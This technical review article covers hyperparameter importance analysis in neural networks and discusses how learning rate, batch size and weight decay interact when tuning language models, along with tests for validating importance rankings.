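Weight decay ranked last overall in the results of Semola and colleagues, but high in the residual networks. The training algorithms differed, and some of the continual learning runs made only one pass through each task's data, which gives weight decay little time to have an effect. The software may also have affected the ranking. Semola and colleagues planned to calculate importances with Optuna, whose fANOVA at the time treated logarithmic ranges as linear, which can hide differences among small values of weight decay.

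### Small interactions and their limits

Interactions between hyperparameters explained 5% to 20% of the variance in the LSTMs' performance, and Greff and colleagues concluded that developers can treat the hyperparameters as approximately independent. They suggested tuning the learning rate on a small network and then using it to train a large one.

The small interaction shares are weak support for this advice, because very bad learning rates can make every interaction look small, as in the six-run example. The plots are better evidence, since the region of good learning rates stayed in the same place as the hidden layer grew from 20 to 200 units, though that is only a tenfold range. There was one clear interaction on the handwriting and music data, where more input noise helped at low learning rates and hurt at high ones. It made little practical difference because performance at the low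 rates was poor.

Interactions also looked small in the residual networks. The learning rate and the number of epochs were both important, but their interaction explained at most 2.6% of the variance on any data set. With only 200 configurations of twelve hyperparameters, the surrogate could easily have missed more complicated interactions.

Other studies found interactions that a ranking of single hyperparameters would miss. In Novello and colleagues' analysis, the number of units ranked 13th of 14 hyperparameters on the Runge function, but batch size paired with the number of units scored noticeably higher than batch size paired with any other low-ranked hyperparameter. Fixing the number of units because of its low rank could therefore be a mistake.

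Hudson and colleagues measured interactions by tuning hyperparameter B, then A, then B again to see whether B's best value had changed. They repeated this from many starting configurations and recorded how often it changed. Among the three hyperparameters in the table above, kernel size had the most influence on the others, so they advise tuning it first. This measure probably overstates the interactions somewhat, because noise can change which of several nearly equal values scores best.

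### Three small grids from 2026

The Shapley effects that Aung and colleagues published in July 2026 come from three complete grids, with one training run per configuration.

| Network | Task | Configurations | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network | Motion of two masses on springs | 288 | R² from near 0 to about 0.99 |
| Convolutional network | 100 classes of images (CIFAR-100) | 384 | Best accuracy about 50% |
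| Fully connected network | Income above or below $50,000 | 288 | Accuracy about 83% to 86% |

A physics-informed network learns from data and from the equations its solution must satisfy. Its hyperparameter grid therefore included how heavily to weight the equations and the data, and the number of points at which to check the equations. The other grids included batch size and batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network.

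The rankings differed between the three tasks, and Aung and colleagues conclude that importance doesn't generalise from one task to another. Their own grids support this less well than the vibration data do, because the three networks have different hyperparameters. Even if the learning rate had the same effect on two of them, its share of the total importance would be smaller in the network whose other hyperparameters had more influence.

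The learning rate also had only two values in each grid, 0.001 and 0.0001. In the LSTM study, good learning rates spanned up to a factor of 100, so two rates that differ by a factor of 10 could both be good, which would make the learning rate look unimportant. The two rates could also score equally if the best rate lies between them, and the main effect would then be zero, as it would be if the learning rate didn't matter.

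This makes it risky to follow their suggestion of fixing the hyperparameters with low scores or giving them only a few values. They acknowledge that the results depend on the search space and the chosen values, and describe the coarse grid as a proof of concept. The user also has to decide which scores count as low.

The findings for the physics-informed network are probably the most informative, because R² varied so widely that random seeds are unlikely to explain all of the variation. In one part of the grid, changing only the activation function from tanh to sine raised R² for the first mass from about 0 to 0.23.

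For the convolutional network, they expect further tuning to bring little improvement, since even the best configuration reached only about 50% accuracy. But their grid did not include weight decay, data augmentation or the number of training epochs, which they fixed at 20. Sharma and colleagues' best residual network reached 72.7% on the same images, with up to 200 epochs. The two networks are too different to compare directly, but the convolutional network may be able to exceed 50% with settings outside the grid.

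### Which rankings recur

The learning rate ranks first in importance more often than any other hyperparameter. It ranked first on all three LSTM data sets, over the whole grid for the protein data, and in most of the continual learning experiments. It also ranked first in the residual networks when Sharma and colleagues compared the best and worst marginals. In all these cases, the researchers had fixed the training algorithm. When Novello and colleagues also varied the optimiser, the learning rate ranked first on one task out of four. In Watanabe and colleagues' image benchmark, which varied much of the network's structure, it never accounted for more than about 10% of the summed main effects on CIFAR-10.

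The other rankings are less consistent, for several different reasons.

| Hyperparameter | Ranked high | Ranked low | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Residual networks | LSTMs | Definition of the learning rate |
| Weight decay | Residual networks | Continual learning | Training algorithm, training length and possibly the scale of the range |
| Number of layers | Networks for tabular data | Convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | Network, data and method; possibly missing runs |
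| Number of epochs | Residual networks, by gap | Residual networks, by variance | Method |
| Data augmentation | Among good configurations | Over the whole search space | The question asked |
| Kernel size, layer 1 | CWRU and SEU vibrations | Gearbox vibrations | Data |

Only the last row clearly shows an effect of the data alone. The rows for epochs and augmentation show that a hyperparameter can move several places in a ranking even when the network and data stay the same. A developer reusing a published ranking should first check that its ranges, method and training algorithm match their own. Even if they do, the vibration results are a reason to test the leading hyperparameters again on the new data.

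## Learning rate, batch size and weight decay in language models

The networks in those studies were small enough to train hundreds of times. Developers train a frontier language model in full only once, or a few times at most, so they have no table of scores to analyse. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) estimate that testing a 5 × 5 grid of learning rates and batch sizes would take about 10²² arithmetic operations for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing 200 configurations, as the residual network study did for each data set, would take eight times as many, and frontier models are far larger.

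Developers therefore tune small models and transfer the results. One way is to find the best settings at several small scales, fit a formula to them and extrapolate. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers, takes the learning rate and batch size from formulas based on the number of training tokens. It checked the learning-rate formula with sweeps only at the smallest and largest model sizes, 60 million and 1 billion parameters.

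Another way is to define the settings so that their best values stay the same as the network grows. μP, the best-known parameterisation of this kind, treats each network as an approximation of an infinitely wide one, so two networks close to the same limit should have similar best settings. Under μP with AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models, doubling the width means halving the learning rate of the hidden layers. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to batch size and training length. Both ways can fail if the developer hasn't allowed for interactions between the settings.

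### Learning rate and weight decay

Each AdamW step changes the network's weights w as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that weights trained with AdamW are a moving average of recent updates. Each step multiplies the old average by 1 − ηλ and adds ηλ times −u/λ, where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and u is the update, which AdamW scales to a roughly constant size. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10,000 steps if η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay leaves this number unchanged.

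Li and colleagues tested whether the loss depends only on ηλ, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. They trained a language model with 164 million parameters at every combination of five learning rates and five weight decays, with each value double the previous one. The answer depended on how many steps the model had taken.

| Batch size (sequences) | Training tokens | Steps | The loss depends mainly on |
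|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 billion | 10,000 | Learning rate |
| 512 | 100 billion | About 200,000 | Learning rate × weight decay |
| 8,192 | 100 billion | 12,500 | Learning rate |

In the long runs with the small batch size, two configurations had almost the same loss curve even though their learning rates differed by a factor of eight, because the product of learning rate and weight decay was the same in both.

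The change probably comes from the size of the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* that normalisation layers cancel the size of most weight matrices, so the effect of each step depends on how far it turns their direction. At first the weights have their starting size, and doubling the learning rate η doubles the turn. Later, their size settles where growth from the updates balances shrinkage from the weight decay λ, at a level proportional to √(η/λ). The turn is then proportional to η/√(η/λ) = √(ηλ), so it depends only on the product ηλ. Settling takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 5,000 steps for a product of 0.0001 and 50,000 for 0.00001.

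The results of an importance analysis of the same grid would therefore depend on how many tokens the models had been trained on. After 5 billion tokens, weight decay would explain almost none of the variance. After 100 billion, its main effect would equal that of the learning rate, because both have five values with the same spacing and only their product matters. Much of the remaining variance would appear as interaction, as it does for the score −(u + v)².

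In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training when text is scarce, using several passes over only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After they tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs together for each size, the larger model did better. The best weight decay was 8 to 32 times the usual value. The best number of epochs doubled, from 8 to 16 for the two smaller models and from 4 to 8 for the two larger ones.

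Kim and colleagues also report that stronger decay allows a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues' product implies the opposite, since doubling the decay should halve the best learning rate. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues' models saw the same text up to 16 times, so the decay also had to keep them from overfitting, while Li and colleagues' model saw each token once. Kim and colleagues changed the number of epochs along with the decay, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decay on the learning rate.

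### Batch size changes the best values of both

In *Seesaw*, Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) trained a 150-million-parameter language model at three batch sizes, trying 28 combinations of learning rate and weight decay at each.

| Batch size (sequences) | Best learning rate | Best weight decay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 3.0125 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 3.0221 |
| 512 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.0455 |

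Between 256 and 512, the best learning rate and weight decay each moved up by one grid step. The grid was coarse, with steps of about a factor of 3 for the learning rate and 10 for the weight decay, so the true best values may have moved less.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive how far they should move. They approximate training by a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous motion with a random part. When steps are small, the gradient computed from each batch is mostly noise. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, and the noise shrinks as 1/√B when the batch size B grows, so the useful part of each update grows as √B. Three effects build up over k steps. The last column shows what happens if the developer quadruples the batch size and doubles both the learning rate and the decay. The amount of data stays the same, so there are a quarter as many steps.

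| Effect | Proportional to | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Random spread (variance) | η²k | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| Systematic progress | ηk√B | 2 × 1/4 × 2 = 1 |
| Pull of weight decay | ηλk | 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1 |

In general, a batch κ times as large needs a learning rate and a weight decay √κ times as large. Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked this with three seeds per setting. The best learning rate stayed the same across batch sizes when rescaled by this rule, but shifted without it.

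The formula for weight decay depends on the software. The common PyTorch version of AdamW multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as in the equation above. The original version applies the decay directly, and then it must grow by κ instead of √κ. Starting from the best pair at batch size 128, the theory makes these predictions for the *Seesaw* sweep:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Decay, PyTorch version | Decay, original version |
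|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0042 | 0.00014 | 0.0002 |
| 512 | 0.0060 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

For the original version, the nearest grid values on a logarithmic scale match the pairs that Meterez and colleagues found, but for the PyTorch version the weight decay at 512 does not match. Their values also make more sense under the original version because, in the PyTorch version, the best pair at 256 would shrink the weights by only about 0.3% over the whole run, which could hardly explain why adding weight decay lowered the loss from 3.035 to 3.022. The grid comparison is a weak test, though, because slightly different best values at 128 would round to other grid points.

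Meterez and colleagues' main experiment is a stronger test of the square-root rule for the learning rate. Under the theory, whenever a training schedule would halve the learning rate, one can instead divide it by √2 and double the batch size. This cut the number of sequential steps by about 36% and barely changed the loss of a 600-million-parameter model at batch size 1,024 (2.7132 instead of 2.7128). For the 150-million-parameter model, the same batch size was about four times the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches start to waste data. Its loss rose from 3.121 to 3.132, and the gap widened with even larger batches. The derivation assumes that noise dominates the gradient, which is no longer true in very large batches.

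### Using a combination to predict the best settings

Both theories lead to the same product, ηλk. When it is constant, the moving average always covers the same fraction of the training run. The number of training steps is k = D/B, where D is the number of training tokens and B is the number per batch, so keeping ηλk constant also keeps B/(ηλD) constant.

*The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) uses this to set the weight decay of language models as they grow. The batch size B grows as D^0.383, rounded to a power of two, and the learning rate grows as √B. If a small run uses a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, and the next run has ten times as many tokens, the batch size doubles, the learning rate rises to 0.0014 and the weight decay falls to 0.014. A developer who knew only that the three settings interact would have to search for this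 combination.

Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale, measured in epochs, stays roughly constant across model and data sizes. We can check this against Kim and colleagues' tuned values, because nobody chose them to fit the theory. One epoch of Kim and colleagues' data takes about 763 steps.

| Parameters | Best learning rate | Best weight decay | 1/(ηλ), in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
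| 300 million | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.41 |

The best decay varies by a factor of four, but the timescale varies by only a factor of two. That is about as close to constant as the search could get, since it changed the decay in factors of two and the learning rate in factors of about three. From 150 to 600 million parameters, the best learning rate fell to a third, so a constant timescale would require three times the decay, and the best decay in the search was four times as high. The theory doesn't explain why the decay doubled between the first two models, which have the same learning rate. However, that rate, 0.003, was the highest in the search, so the true best learning rates for these two models may be higher.

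### Training algorithm and batch size

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compares five training algorithms on a small language model, retuning each at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 nats (the unit of the loss). At 2 million tokens it came third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. Muon's loss was 0.0035 nats lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at 2 million. Averaged over those two batch sizes, Muon and Shampoo differ by only 0.0001 nats, so a main effect would hide the reversal, as it does in the four-run example. Seed noise could account for part of the differences of a few thousandths of a nat, but SOAP's gap to Shampoo at 2 million tokens is larger.

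They also looked for one rule that would adapt Muon's settings to any batch size, testing 216 candidate rules on the language model and 648 on an image classifier. The best rule for language kept the learning rates fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. The best rule for images raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size and kept the weight decay fixed. Even for language alone, square-root scaling of the learning rates was best at batch sizes of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but fixed learning rates were best at 1 and 2 million.

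The best language rule keeps ηλk constant. A rule that Dang and colleagues derived for Muon from a stochastic differential equation also keeps it constant, by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and leaving the weight decay unchanged. But with batches of 1 million tokens or more, that rule did worse than leaving both settings unchanged. Keeping ηλk constant therefore predicts the product of learning rate and weight decay, but not how to divide the change between them. The image rule doesn't keep ηλk constant.

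Dang and colleagues explain the failures with a simplified model in which the loss is a bowl that is steep in some directions and flat in others. The best learning rate grows as √B in directions where noise dominates and as B in steep directions with little noise, so a single learning rate can't follow both rules.

They tested this explanation during language-model training by making the batch 16 times as large partway through, which raised the loss. They then kept small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions, which removed 35% to 59.5% of the increase for most of training. Using 768 random directions changed the increase by at most 3%. This intervention supports a mechanism, which variance shares alone can't do, although the effect disappeared near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling.

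The same model can explain why the best algorithm changes with batch size. Some algorithms speed up progress in flat directions but also amplify the noise there. Dang and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent can therefore be better with small batches, and Newton's method, which corrects for curvature, better with large ones, even when each algorithm uses its best settings.

### Where the rules disagree

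*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published rules for weight decay under Muon and μP. They set the decay inversely proportional to the amount of data, the square root of the product of data and parameter count, or the network's width. None of them depends on the number of epochs. Going from Kim and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model to their 600-million-parameter model doubles the width and leaves the data unchanged, so the rules would multiply the decay by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively, but the search found a factor of 4. Kim and colleagues used AdamW without μP, so this doesn't refute the rules, but it shows that they can fail badly outside the settings they came from.

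Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the best learning rate rises, falls or stays the same with more data. In their own runs, it stayed nearly constant while the best weight decay fell. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it fell roughly as 1/√κ when they trained for κ times as many steps and changed nothing else. These results may be compatible, because if ηλk has to stay near some value and the weight decay can't fall, the learning rate has to. Li and colleagues also found that the best learning rate was lower at a batch size of 8,192 than at 512, which contradicts the square-root rule.

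Yang and colleagues tested the usual assumption that the best learning rate follows a straight line when plotted against scale on logarithmic axes. They trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens. At the larger scales, the best learning rates lay above the line, so extrapolating from small runs gave values that were too low. The effective learning rate, which measures how far each step rotates the weights, stayed much closer to a straight line.

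The table covers the largest model and data set. The first column gives the compute for the preliminary runs, which used the same model with less data, as a share of the compute for one full run. The other columns give how much extra training would make up for the wrong learning rate.

| Preliminary compute | Extrapolating the learning rate | Extrapolating the effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
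| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

They again explain this by how the weights settle. Longer training calls for a lower effective learning rate. Once the weights have settled, halving the effective rate requires cutting the learning rate to a quarter, but before then cutting it to half is enough. With a learning rate of 2⁻¹⁶ and a weight decay of 0.1, settling takes about 330,000 steps, more than the 200,000 in their longest runs. The best learning rate therefore falls more slowly at large scales than the small runs suggest.

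### What small models can show about large ones

A good transfer method keeps the best value of a hyperparameter the same. The variance shares can still change, because they also depend on how quickly the loss rises away from that value and on which values make training fail.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate learning rates, weight decays and other settings for 13 types of module within a transformer. At 50 million parameters, a model with shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. When they transferred the separate settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 420 times the compute, a model with shared settings needed only about 1.3 times as much training. They don't know whether separate settings matter less in large models or merely transferred imperfectly. Either way, tunability measured on the small model would overstate the gain at the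 larger scale.

The best weight decay can also change with model size. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), every constant weight decay tested improved on no decay at 162 and 405 million parameters, but at 1.4 billion, only the two smallest values helped, and only slightly. A schedule from the smallest model, with a decay of 0.15 for the first 44% of training and none afterward, transferred without retuning and beat the best constant decay at 1.4 billion parameters by 0.026 nats.

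Small models are a better guide to a large model's hyperparameters when they are trained in a similar way. When Kim and colleagues used the 150-million-parameter model's best weight decay for every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew. But when the data grew in proportion to the parameters, the best weight decay stayed around 0.8 and the best number of epochs around 16. An importance analysis on small models should therefore match the large run's ratio of tokens to parameters, number of epochs and value of ηλk.

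The developer can then repeat the same small grid at three model sizes and treat size as one more hyperparameter. If a setting interacts strongly with size, its importance in the small models is a poor guide to its importance in the large one. If it doesn't, the ranking is more likely to hold, but three sizes may still be too few to reveal an interaction. In Yang and colleagues' results, the trend in the best learning rate looked nearly straight over the smaller scales and bent only at the larger ones.

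## Testing whether an importance ranking is right

A developer can test an importance ranking before using it to decide which hyperparameters to leave untuned. The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest. Tuning tests are stronger than repeated analysis because they measure the results of acting on the ranking.

| Test | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recover a known function | The method can find the right answer | The network may be harder to analyse than the function |
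| Resample the runs and use new seeds | The ranking is not just luck | Every repetition may have the same bias |
| Compare methods that answer the same question | The ranking doesn't depend on one calculation | The methods may share the same poor data |
| Tune only the top-ranked hyperparameters | They are enough for a good score | Other hyperparameters might do as well |
| Fix one hyperparameter and tune the rest | What leaving it untuned costs | Two that substitute for each other can both look unimportant |

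### Recovering a known function

Researchers who invent a test function know the right ranking in advance. Wang, Nabney and Golbabaee (2026), in *Importance-Aware Scheduling for High-Dimensional Hyperparameter Optimization*, used such functions to check N-RReliefF, a method that compares similar configurations:

1. Take one run and find the runs with the most similar configurations.
2. For each of these neighbours, record how much each hyperparameter differs and how much the score differs.
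3. Give a hyperparameter more weight if small changes in it consistently come with large changes in the score.
4. Repeat this for every run, convert the totals to positive numbers and rescale them to add up to 1.

N-RReliefF needs no surrogate model, but the weights it gives hyperparameters are not shares of the variance. In the four-run example, changing only the learning rate moves the accuracy by 20 or 8 points, and changing only the batch size moves it by 10 or 18. Both average 14 points, so if each run's neighbours are the two runs that differ from it in one setting, N-RReliefF gives the two hyperparameters equal weights. The interaction contributes to both weights but can't be identified from them.

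Wang and colleagues built five functions with 5 to 50 inputs, gave the inputs true weights falling from 1 to 0.001, and drew 500 random points from each function. The correlation between true and estimated weights averaged 0.99 with 5 inputs, 0.93 with 10, 0.80 with 30 and 0.76 with 50. The lowest value was 0.55, for a 50-input function with strong interactions.

The correlation of 0.99 is little evidence that the method ranks the last four of the five inputs correctly. The five true weights are about 1, 0.18, 0.03, 0.006 and 0.001, so a method that gave all the importance to the first input would still have a correlation of 0.986.

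A better test uses a function that resembles the developer's own problem. The fitted surrogate can serve as this function because fANOVA can compute its importances exactly. The developer can use it to generate scores for the configurations in the log, add seed noise and repeat the analysis. If the analysis does not recover the surrogate's importances, the log is too small or too uneven. A simpler check is to shuffle the real scores among the configurations and run the analysis again. No hyperparameter matters in the shuffled data, so any importance the analysis finds there is due to chance and shows how large such errors can be.

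### Resampling and new seeds

Suppose seed noise in the four-run example has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer retrained all four networks many times, the learning rate and batch size would swap ranks in about 24% of the repetitions, but the interaction would be the largest effect in more than 99%. The developer can therefore rely on the interaction ranking first, but not on the order of the two main effects.

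With a larger log, the developer can estimate this uncertainty without new training. They randomly draw as many runs as the log contains, allowing repeats, then refit the surrogate and recompute the importances, repeating the process a few hundred times. If some configurations were run with several seeds, all the runs of a configuration should be drawn together. Resampling can't correct a log that misses part of the search space, because every resample misses the same part.

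Repeating the whole search with a new seed is a more thorough test, because the new search may visit different regions of the hyperparameter space. Hutter and colleagues averaged their Auto-WEKA importances over 25 separate optimiser runs per data set. Their table gives only the averages, so readers can't tell how often the second- and third-ranked hyperparameters swapped ranks between runs.

### Agreement between methods and studies

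Methods can produce different rankings even when none of them is wrong. For nine tabular data sets, Wever and colleagues list the two most important of a network's seven hyperparameters according to fANOVA, their sensitivity game and their tunability game. fANOVA and the sensitivity game both measure variance, yet their top two hyperparameters were the same on only two data sets and had none in common on two others. One reason is that fANOVA averages over the other hyperparameters, while the sensitivity game keeps them at their defaults.

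A useful comparison changes only the calculation and keeps the question, ranges, region and outcome the same. For example, the developer could fit a random forest and a Gaussian process to the same runs, then apply fANOVA to each. If the rankings differ, at least one of the surrogate models is unreliable.

Agreement between studies can also look stronger than it is. *To tune or not to tune?* (Bahmani, El Shawi and colleagues, 2021) applied fANOVA to six classifiers on 200 data sets, with 500 random configurations of each classifier per data set. For random forests and AdaBoost, which both combine many decision trees, it found the same two leading hyperparameters as *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* had found on 100 data sets. The finding evidently doesn't depend on one collection of runs. But both studies used fANOVA, data sets from OpenML and largely the same hyperparameter ranges,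 so a fault in the method or the ranges could have caused the same error in both.

### Tuning only the top-ranked hyperparameters

In 2014, Hutter and colleagues tested their rankings by using the optimiser SMAC to tune only the hyperparameters that fANOVA had ranked as important. They tuned 3 of 8 hyperparameters for an image-classification neural network and 10 of 76 for the optimisation program CPLEX. The smaller searches gave good results and often improved faster than searches of the full space.

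Hutter and colleagues warn that this is not a faster way to tune on a small budget, because the rankings came from earlier SMAC runs in the full space, and a developer would have to do those runs first. The experiment also lacks a control. Eight hyperparameters give 56 possible triples, and tuning some of the others might have worked just as well. Comparing the chosen triple with a few random ones would show how much the ranking contributed.

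Wever and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare importance measures. On each of the nine tabular data sets, they tuned only the two hyperparameters that each measure ranked highest. Overall, the pairs from the tunability game gave the best accuracy during the search, followed by those from the sensitivity game and then fANOVA. The searches based on fANOVA also stopped improving earlier. In the published version, Wever and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more useful than fANOVA's for choosing what to tune.

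That conclusion is reasonable, but the test measures tuning gains from the default, which the tunability game is designed to find and fANOVA is not. In the four-run example, suppose the default is the large batch with the low learning rate, which scores 80. fANOVA ranks the learning rate first, and tuning it alone raises the score to 88. Tunability ranks the batch size first, and tuning it alone raises the score to 90. fANOVA's top choice therefore scores 2 points lower, although both calculations are exact.

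The two hyperparameters with the highest Shapley values may not be the best pair to tune. If they are substitutes, like the transformer's learning rate and momentum, tuning both adds little over tuning one. Seven hyperparameters form only 21 pairs, and the tunability game already contains a predicted best score for each pair. A developer who can tune only two should choose the pair with the highest predicted score.

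### Using importances during the search

Wang and colleagues avoid the need for a separate set of earlier runs by estimating importance during tuning. Their method, Greedy Importance First (GIF), had 500 trials in total and used them as follows:

1. Spend the first 100 trials on an ordinary search of the full space, using a random 60% of the data where there is a data set to sample.
2. Compute importances with N-RReliefF and sort the hyperparameters into groups, each containing at most a third of them.
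3. Divide the next round of trials among the groups in proportion to their importance, with at least one trial per group.
4. Tune each group while the other hyperparameters keep their values from the best configuration so far.
5. If no group improves the score, spend some trials on the full space, up to a fifth of the total budget. Then recompute the importances and start the next round.

On the five test functions, GIF was compared with five other search methods, including random search and Bayesian optimisation. It made the best overall progress in 20% of repetitions with 5 inputs, 60% with 10, and 100% with 30 or 50. On a benchmark that predicts an image network's accuracy from 33 choices about its structure, GIF overtook the other methods after about 340 trials.

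In tests on small models with 6 to 9 hyperparameters, GIF was the best of ten methods on 75% of the tasks, with an average rank of 2.72. If "best" means first place, GIF must have averaged about eighth on the remaining tasks. Concentrating trials on a few hyperparameters may give poor results when the early ranking is wrong.

GIF can also reinforce early mistakes, because it runs few trials that change the value of a hyperparameter with a low early score. Later rounds then have little evidence to correct that score. The full-space trials reduce this problem, and Wang and colleagues report that removing them was especially harmful when there were many inputs.

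In another comparison, they replaced the importances with random numbers and report that performance got worse. This control, which the 2014 experiment lacked, suggests that the importance estimates themselves help. However, they ran it only on the test functions, whose weights differ by a factor of 1,000 by design. In three of the five functions, the best value of each input is 0 whatever the other inputs are, so tuning the groups separately doesn't miss any good combinations. Neural networks may not have these properties.

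The tree-boosting study by Koster and Sigrist is evidence against leaving low-ranked hyperparameters at their defaults. In their analysis, no small group of hyperparameters was important enough to justify fixing the rest. One of their comparisons also supports this. They ran a full grid search over four hyperparameters, keeping the others at their defaults, and a random search over seven, with 135 trials for each search. They scaled the results so that 1 is the best score on a data set and 0 is its tenth percentile.

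| Search | Regression (R²) | Classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| All defaults | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Grid over four hyperparameters | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Random search over seven | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| SMAC over seven | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The grid also tried fewer values of some hyperparameters, so the untuned ones may not explain the whole difference. The grid and the random search were about equal on log loss, another measure of classification performance.

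These results are compatible with those for GIF, which gives less important hyperparameters fewer trials but still tunes all of them. Both sets of results support using importances to decide what to tune first, but not to remove hyperparameters from the search without a further test.

### Fixing one hyperparameter and tuning the rest

*Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* reports the largest test of this kind. It covers three older classifiers (support vector machines, random forests and AdaBoost), each with at most six hyperparameters, and no neural networks. The test fixes one hyperparameter, tunes the others by random search and records the best score. It repeats this at each of ten values spread over the range of a numerical hyperparameter, or at every option of a categorical one. The more important the hyperparameter, the lower the average of these best scores should be.

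The test uses several fixed values because, in preliminary experiments, fixing an important hyperparameter at a good default made it look unimportant.

The results agreed with the fANOVA rankings. For support vector machines, leaving gamma untuned hurt performance most, followed by the penalty on errors. Gamma controls how far each training example's influence reaches. However, the paper cautions that this agreement doesn't mean tuning only the top hyperparameters is enough, and recommends tuning all of them when the budget allows.

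Part of the agreement with fANOVA comes from the design of the two methods, which both average over the whole range. In the six-run example, the best scores at the three learning rates are 90, 88 and 10, which average 63. The best scores at the two batch sizes are 90 and 88, which average 89. The lower average makes the learning rate look far more important, but only because one of its values breaks training. Without that value, both averages are 89.

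A developer deciding whether to leave a hyperparameter at its default should fix it at that default. Suppose the default in the four-run example is the small batch with the high learning rate, which scores 70:

| Fixed at the default | Best score | Loss compared with tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 90 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 88 | 2 |
| Both | 70 | 20 |

If tuning either of two hyperparameters makes up for fixing the other, each looks nearly unimportant by itself. The developer should therefore fix all the hyperparameters they don't plan to tune at once, tune the rest, and compare the result with tuning everything on the same budget.

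With eight hyperparameters and 50 trials per search, fixing each hyperparameter in turn at its default and tuning the other seven takes 400 training runs, plus 50 for a search that tunes all eight. Fixing each one at ten different values would take 4,000. Search results also vary by chance, so small drops in performance need repeated searches to confirm them. If the network takes a lot of compute to train, the developer can run these searches on the surrogate and train only the winning configurations.

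### Failure signs and what to report

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a few failed runs changes the ranking | Failures dominate the variance | Report both rankings and analyse the good configurations separately |
| Shuffled scores give similar importances | Too few runs or too much noise | Collect more runs before ranking anything |
| Two hyperparameters keep swapping places in resamples | Their importances are too close to separate | Report a tie |
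| The main effects leave much of the variance unexplained | Interactions or noise | Retrain some configurations with new seeds and compute the pairwise shares |
| Tuning randomly chosen hyperparameters works as well | The ranking doesn't identify tuning gains | Measure tunability from the current default, or tune everything |
| Fixing two hyperparameters together costs much more than fixing either alone | They substitute for each other | Keep at least one in the search |

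A published importance plot also needs enough information for readers to interpret it. The learning rate's importance is 14.5% in the four-run example and 97% in the six-run example only because the range differs, and a bar chart may not show the range. The table lists the minimum information to report, with invented entries for an image classifier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Ranges | Learning rate 0.0001 to 0.1, logarithmic; batch size 16, 32 or 64; weight decay 0.00001 to 0.01, logarithmic |
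| Sampling | Random, uniform on the stated scales |
| Runs and seeds | 300 configurations, 30 of them trained with a second seed |
| Surrogate error | Typical error on held-out runs: 1.2 points overall, 0.5 among the top 20% |
| Method | fANOVA on a random forest, shares of total variance without rescaling |
| Region | Whole search space; separate plot for the top 20% |
| Interactions | Pairs 22%; larger combinations and noise 15% |
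| Uncertainty | Learning rate 38%, with 95% of resamples between 31% and 46% |

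## Whether importance analysis makes deep learning more transparent

Even an importance ranking that passes every test answers only some of the questions people have about a neural network. They may want to know why one training recipe scores higher than another, how a setting produces its effect, or why a trained network gives a particular answer. The table applies these questions to the four-run example, assuming the network classifies animal photographs.

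| What someone wants explained | Example | What importance analysis provides |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between recipes | Why does the small batch score 90 with the low learning rate but 70 with the high one? | The size of each setting's effect and of the interaction |
| Mechanism | What goes wrong during training with a small batch and a high learning rate? | A hint about where to look |
| Individual outputs | Why does the trained network label this fox a dog? | Almost nothing |

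### Differences between recipes

Importance analysis gives its strongest evidence about differences between recipes, because developers set the hyperparameters themselves. In a complete grid or a random sample of settings, nothing else about a run influences its batch size, so any difference in average scores between batch sizes is, apart from chance, an effect of batch size. A survey of published models would be much weaker evidence. If well-funded laboratories used larger batches and also had better data, large batches would go with high scores even if they had no effect.

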